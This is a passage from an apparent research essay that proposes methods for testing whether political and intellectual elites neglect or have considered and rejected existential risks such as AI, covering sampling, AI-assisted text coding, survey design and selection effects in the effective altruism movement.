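Someone who has rejected an argument can usually say where it goes wrong, while someone who says only that it sounds like a film has probably never considered it. Thorstad can name the assumption he thinks fails, as can Kapoor and his colleagues. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also address the question in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*.

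The best way to tell neglect from disagreement is to see how people respond when they first hear the case properly. Many should change their minds if they had never considered it, but few if they had already rejected it. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics together with worried experts, the sceptics still thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, so they had considered the case and rejected it. By contrast, nearly half of the British politicians who were new to ControlAI's campaign signed its statement after a briefing. That suggests many had not thought about the risk before, though some may have signed because a persuasive visitor asked them to.

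A reason for dismissing a risk can also stop applying. Bengio set the arguments aside while he thought human-level AI was far off, and changed his mind when the models improved, which is good evidence that he had dismissed them for that reason. An economist who dismissed the danger in 2015 because machines could not hold a conversation, and who still dismisses it without giving a new reason, probably never considered it very seriously.

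Published work can be a misleading guide to whether scholars have neglected an argument or considered and rejected it. Thorstad refuses to use academic journals to answer forum posts, and he says the longest defence he can find of the central argument that advanced AI would end the time of perils is a forum comment of a paragraph or two. A search of the journals would find no rebuttal of that argument, although he has read it and thinks it is wrong.

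## How to test engagement fairly

Most studies of effective altruists and other elites compare a survey of one group with speeches by another, often from a different year. A fair test would apply the same measures to everyone. Researchers would also have to make most of their decisions before seeing any results, because almost every decision can favour one side.

### Choose the people first

Political scientists identify elites by the positions people hold, by their part in important decisions, or by asking insiders who has influence. Using positions is safest here, because a list of office-holders does not depend on anyone's interest in extinction. DeZIM, a German research institute, took this approach in a study that defined elites as people whose positions in powerful organisations let them regularly affect political outcomes.

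Few scholars and authors are influential because of a position they hold, so researchers need to select them by prominence. They could draw names from existing lists of the most cited scholars in each discipline, columnists at the largest newspapers and best-selling non-fiction writers. Researchers would keep anyone who became famous by writing about extinction or who has ties to effective altruism. Each discipline also needs a fixed quota, so that neither philosophers nor economists dominate the sample.

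### Choose the risks, the words and the dates

A fair test should cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics, AI, extreme climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It should report a separate result for each, because speeches about climate change would far outnumber the rest in a combined total.

Researchers should search not only for "existential risk" but also for ordinary phrases such as "nuclear war", "wipe out humanity" and "end of civilisation", which arms-control diplomats are more likely to use. These searches will also return film reviews and figures of speech, so someone has to read each passage and decide whether it mentions a danger only in passing, discusses a disaster that could kill a large share of humanity, or discusses extinction or permanent collapse.

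The dates matter just as much. A critic who stopped counting in August 2026 and a defender who started in September would reach very different conclusions about Congress. Fixing the period in advance prevents either from choosing dates that favor their case. Including an earlier period would also show whether attention lasts after news coverage fades.

### Count shares as well as totals

Comparing raw totals favors groups that publish more. Suppose a forum publishes 5,000 posts in a year, 1,000 of them about extinction, while a newspaper publishes 50,000 articles, 1,500 of them about extinction. The newspaper has published more on the subject, but extinction accounts for 20 percent of the forum's output and only 3 percent of the newspaper's. Bostrom's dung beetle chart compares totals, so it cannot show what share of their effort scholars gave to dung beetles or extinction.

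A forum that exists to discuss such risks still has an unfair advantage over a general newspaper. A better test would cover everything a person said or published during the period, wherever it appeared, and measure how much of it concerned each danger. Researchers should also report how many people raised the subject, because one senator could account for half the speeches.

Political scientists already have methods for testing engagement, developed in research on how issues compete for the limited attention of politicians and the press, known as agenda-setting. The field's best-known coding scheme, the Comparative Agendas Project, sorts political texts into 21 policy topics. According to *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), scholars have used the scheme for more than three decades, on material including executive speeches and questions to ministers. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (Kuzman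 Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) applied it to more than 8 million speeches from 28 European parliaments, so anyone can now calculate what share of a parliament's speeches concerns, say, health or defence.

Human extinction is not one of the 21 topics, so researchers would have to add it, and few speeches would be about it. Kuzman Pungeršek's team had a similar problem with public lands, a topic that covers national parks and forest fires. In a random sample of 34,800 speeches, their AI model found only 145 on public lands, too few to train a smaller model to recognise the topic. They searched the whole collection for likely phrases, had the larger model check the results, and found 779 more. The smaller model's accuracy on the topic then rose from 0.30 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. A study of extinction could train its model in the same way, but it should leave out the extra speeches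 when calculating the share of speeches on each topic, because a keyword search finds far more speeches about extinction than a random sample would.

### Let AI models do the reading, with checks

Nobody can read everything that several hundred public figures have said, so AI models would have to classify most of it. Simple agreement with a human is a poor test of how well they do this. If 2 percent of speeches mention extinction, a model that always answers "no" will be right 98 percent of the time.

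Researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if coders assigned labels at random in the same proportions. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.8 is good and about 0.67 is the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions.

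In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated coding tasks from 14 published political science studies with 13 AI models. The three researchers also coded the same texts themselves, without discussing them. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for spotting emotive rhetoric. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed more, their agreement averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had agreement with them between 0.47 and 0.64. Models also tended to disagree about the texts that divided the humans.

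When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, with more precise definitions and rules for mixed cases, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. "Does the speaker say that AI could kill all or nearly all people?" is a much better instruction than "Does this speech express concern about existential risk?", because coders would disagree about how the second applies to a senator who says that AI "could destroy us".

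Some passages will remain unclear, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing them into a category. If coders find that 30 of 1,000 speeches clearly warn of extinction and another 20 might, they would report a share of 3 to 5 percent.

Good agreement on individual texts does not guarantee a correct conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Even the best of these models gave the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses. A dishonest researcher could have chosen among models and reworded the instructions to produce a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses in which no real difference existed.

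They treat human labels as the truth, which Nakamura's team thinks is a mistake, and they tested older models. But their warning is particularly relevant here, because a model might detect "x-risk" on a forum and miss a diplomat's careful reference to "unacceptable consequences for all mankind". The measured difference between effective altruists and diplomats would then partly reflect style. Researchers should publish their choice of models and the exact instructions in advance, have people code several hundred texts from each group, and check the model's errors separately for each group. They should also distrust small differences, since Baumann's team found error rates close to 70 percent near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

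### Measure speech, belief, sacrifice and policy separately

A single index of speeches, survey answers, donations and laws would hide the most interesting results, which are the differences between what elites say and what they do. A government that rarely mentions asteroids but has done a good deal about them might get the same middling score as a politician who often talks about AI risk but votes against every bill on it.

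The measures can also give different results for the same people, as they do in research on whether the press influences parliaments. According to *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?* (2016), most studies that compare news coverage with parliamentary records find some influence, but surveys that ask members of parliament about it suggest a stronger one. Politicians' accounts of their own attention therefore can't replace records of what they did.

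Researchers should measure engagement by actions that require some sacrifice, and choose actions that suit each group. For a donor, the best measure is the share of their giving that goes to each risk, and for a scholar it might be the share of their working time. A legislator can show engagement by assigning staff to a risk, sponsoring a bill or voting against the party. Institutions make policy, so researchers should compare laws and budgets between governments rather than credit them to individual members.

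Measuring belief requires a survey, and the order of the questions matters. *Wiki surveys*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which some people chose what they most wanted in a job from five options, while others answered in their own words. Nearly 60 percent of the second group's answers were not among the five options. Interviewers should therefore ask people what dangers they worry about before mentioning extinction. If UCL's survey had begun by asking for the probability of extinction, more than 3 percent of AI researchers might have named it as their main worry.

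Prompted questions can still help if researchers disguise the subject. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* hid effective altruism among 19 unrelated items because some respondents might claim to know any term that sounds familiar. A survey of elites could hide "nuclear winter" and "mirror bacteria" in the same way, and add an invented danger to catch people who claim to know terms they don't.

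### Get elites to answer

Response rates in surveys of politicians have ranged from about 10 percent to about 90 percent. From 1987 to 2017, face-to-face interviews got response rates more than 20 percentage points higher than questionnaires sent by post or online. In a randomised trial, Giger and Pereira (2025, *Invitation letters increase response rates in elite surveys*) found that German and British local politicians were more likely to complete a survey if the invitation came by post instead of email.

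A low response rate does less harm if the people who answer resemble those who do not. But *Surveying individual political elites* (Walgrave and Joly, 2017) found that in Belgium, Canada and Israel, leaders and members of the executive were among the least likely to take part. A survey of politicians may therefore mostly represent backbenchers. Public records avoid this gap because researchers can code a minister's speeches whether or not she agrees to an interview.

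Politicians who do answer may say what sounds best. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, experiments can reduce this problem. For example, researchers could ask half of the respondents how much to spend on preventing a disaster that would kill 90 percent of humanity, and the other half how much to spend on preventing one that would kill everyone. If both halves give the same answer, they probably place little extra value on preventing extinction itself.

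### Score quality, and say in advance what is enough

People can talk about extinction often and still reason badly about it. One way to score quality is to remove the names from a sample of texts and ask judges from both sides whether each text gives a reason, addresses an objection and proposes something specific. Without the names, judges would find it harder to favour their friends.

Forecasts provide another check because they can be compared with what happens. Everyone in the study could give probabilities for the same 20 events over the next two years, such as a new arms-control treaty or an AI company's delay of a model for safety reasons. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had been resolved, and most individual forecasters had done no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. More importantly, the institute's *What did forecasters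 get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. Good forecasts would therefore show that a person follows the subject closely, but would not show whose estimate of extinction risk is right.

Before they measure engagement, researchers also have to say how much would be enough, so that neither side can choose a standard to fit the result. For public spending, they could use the cost-benefit standard and state a range for the size of the risk. Speeches have no comparable standard, so people from both sides would have to agree on a figure and publish it.

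### Why members of a movement differ from everyone else

Even researchers who did all this could misread the most striking result, which would almost certainly be the gap between effective altruists and other people. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 graduates, 5 percent, or 500, are concerned about existential risk. A new community recruits half of the concerned graduates and 1 percent of the rest, which gives it 250 concerned members and 95 others. Of its 345 members, 72 percent are concerned, compared with 2.6 percent of the graduates outside it, even though joining changed nobody's mind.

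This is a selection effect, meaning that the groups differ because of who joined. If the community had instead recruited 345 graduates at random and persuaded 71 percent of those who were not already concerned, a survey of its members would give the same result.

| What the community did | Concerned members | Share of members | Share of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracted concerned people and changed nobody | 250 of 345 | 72% | 2.6% |
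| Recruited at random and persuaded most members | 250 of 345 | 72% | 5% |

Whether the community attracted concerned people or persuaded them matters for the dispute about neglect. If it only attracted people who were already concerned, the share of all the graduates who are concerned is still 5 percent, but if it persuaded them, the share has risen to 7.3 percent. In the first case, a critic who excludes the community as a special case will find that only 2.6 percent are concerned, about half the true rate among graduates.

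Departures can have the same effect as recruitment. If 1,000 people joined, 250 of them concerned, and 655 of the other 750 later lost interest and left, the community would again have 345 members, 72 percent of them concerned.

Selection does not make the members' concern any less real, so the 72 percent can still be used to judge whether effective altruists pay more attention than other people. But it doesn't show that the movement makes people take extinction seriously, or that other graduates would think the same if they were equally well informed. Selection affects legislators too. Parties may choose candidates who talk about hospitals and jobs, so legislators may have been silent about extinction before they took office.

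In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that respondents' engagement with effective altruism predicted their priorities far better than anything else in the 2024 EA Survey. That could mean involvement changes people's priorities, or that people who already worry about AI find more to do in the movement.

### Separate selection from influence

The simplest remedy is to match each effective altruist with someone outside the movement who has the same level of education, works in the same field and is about the same age, and then compare the two groups. This removes differences that arise because the movement has many young computer scientists, but probably not the most important differences. Demographics had only small effects on priorities in the EA Survey, so two people can be demographically alike and still differ in whatever led one of them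 to join.

It would also help to match people on their moral outlook. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022) surveyed New York University students for *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*. They found that 8.8 percent were extremely sympathetic to the movement's basic ideas, and that only 14.5 percent of these students had heard of it. The rest are a good comparison group, because they think like effective altruists but the movement has not influenced them directly. If they already worry about extinction as much as members do, selection explains most of the gap.

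Another remedy is to follow people over time. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time?*, matched the answers of 184 people who took the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017. About 20 percent had raised AI to a top or near-top priority and about 4 percent had lowered it, so some members changed their minds after joining. However, people who had never heard of effective altruism also heard more about AI in those years. The 184 were also fewer than a tenth of the 2015 respondents, and people who lost interest were probably less likely to answer again.

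A better study would start before people joined and also follow similar people who never did. If concern rose from 10 to 40 percent among those who joined and from 10 to 20 percent among the others, joining would account for about 20 points of the rise, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Researchers can test the effect of a selective programme by comparing applicants who scored just above the threshold for admission with those who scored just below it. Mo and Conn (2017) did this in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, using a survey of more than 32,000 applicants to Teach For America, which sends graduates to teach in poor communities for two years. Both groups had wanted to join and were almost equally qualified, so a difference in their later views probably came from the programme. Those who got in became more likely to blame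 poverty on an unfair system. MATS or Horizon could run the same comparison if they kept scores for their applicants. It would show how the programme affects people who already wanted to join, but not how it would affect an ordinary legislator.

Comparisons with supporters of other causes would show whether effective altruists are unusual. Members of an arms-control group will worry about nuclear war, and members of a climate organisation about warming, for much the same reasons that readers of LessWrong worry about AI. Measuring how much each group engages with dangers outside its speciality would reveal more. By that measure, effective altruists may do well on pandemics and badly on climate change.

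Researchers should also compare people of similar standing: the heads of effective altruist organisations with the heads of other charities and campaigns, and ordinary members with ordinary members. Comparing Ord with the average economist would overstate how engaged effective altruists are relative to other elites, and comparing an occasional forum reader with the head of the World Health Organization would understate it.

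### A study that someone could run in 2027

The study would cover the United States and Britain, where most of the existing evidence comes from. It would need seven samples.

| Group | Number | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 400 | At random from Congress and the House of Commons |
| Scholars, columnists and authors | 400 | At random from lists of the most prominent, with quotas |
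| Leaders of effective altruist organisations | 100 | Senior staff of the largest by budget |
| Leaders of arms-control and climate organisations | 100 | The same |
| Effective altruists | 500 | At random from membership and mailing lists |
| Members of arms-control and climate organisations | 500 | The same |
| Other graduates | 500 | Matched to the effective altruists on education, field, age and country |

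AI models would code everything the 1,000 people in the first four groups said or published in two periods: the year to June 2026, which ended just before the attack on Hugging Face, and all of 2027. This would be cheap. Kuzman Pungeršek's team paid about $100 to have a model code its 34,800 training speeches, although books are longer and would cost more to code. Interviews and human coding would cost far more than using AI models.

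Interviewers would invite people by post and interview legislators in person where possible. They would begin with an open question about the greatest dangers to humanity this century, then ask people to estimate probabilities, divide an imaginary budget, and report their recent donations and how they use their working time. If a quarter of the 400 legislators agreed, there would be 100 interviews. A result of 5 percent from those interviews would have a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with about 2 points for the public records of all 400.

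To separate neglect from disagreement, interviewers would give a randomly chosen half of the respondents a short case for taking extinction more seriously, written by people who hold that view, and a reply written by people who reject it. Six months later, they would ask everyone the same questions. Changes in the answers of the half who had read nothing would show how much the news had shifted opinion.

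The thresholds below are examples, and the two sides would need to agree on the actual ones before the study began. The figures for speech and open answers leave out climate change.

| Measure | Would support the charge of neglect | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and writing | Under 5% of elites discuss a danger to human survival at any length in a year | Over 20% do |
| Open question | Under 5% name such a danger | Over 20% do |
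| Effect of reading both cases | At least 25% more raise their priority than in the other half | Under 10% more do, and most can say why they disagree |
| Public spending | Below the cost-benefit standard even at sceptics' estimates of the risk | At or above the standard at those estimates |

Results between these thresholds would leave the question open, and the rows could also disagree with one another.

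The counterclaim that effective altruists engage heavily would be stronger if they gave more money and time to these dangers than the matched graduates did, and engaged more than arms-control and climate campaigners with dangers outside each group's speciality. It would be weaker if their lead was limited to AI, or appeared in what they said but not in the money and time they gave. To test whether the movement also changes people, the researchers could find 600 students who are sympathetic to its ideas but have never heard of it, and invite a random half to an introductory course. Finding that many would require surveying about 8,000 students, based on the rate Caviola's team found. If 30 percent of those invited attended, and concern a year later was 6 points higher in the invited half than in the other half, the course would have raised attendees' concern by about 20 points.
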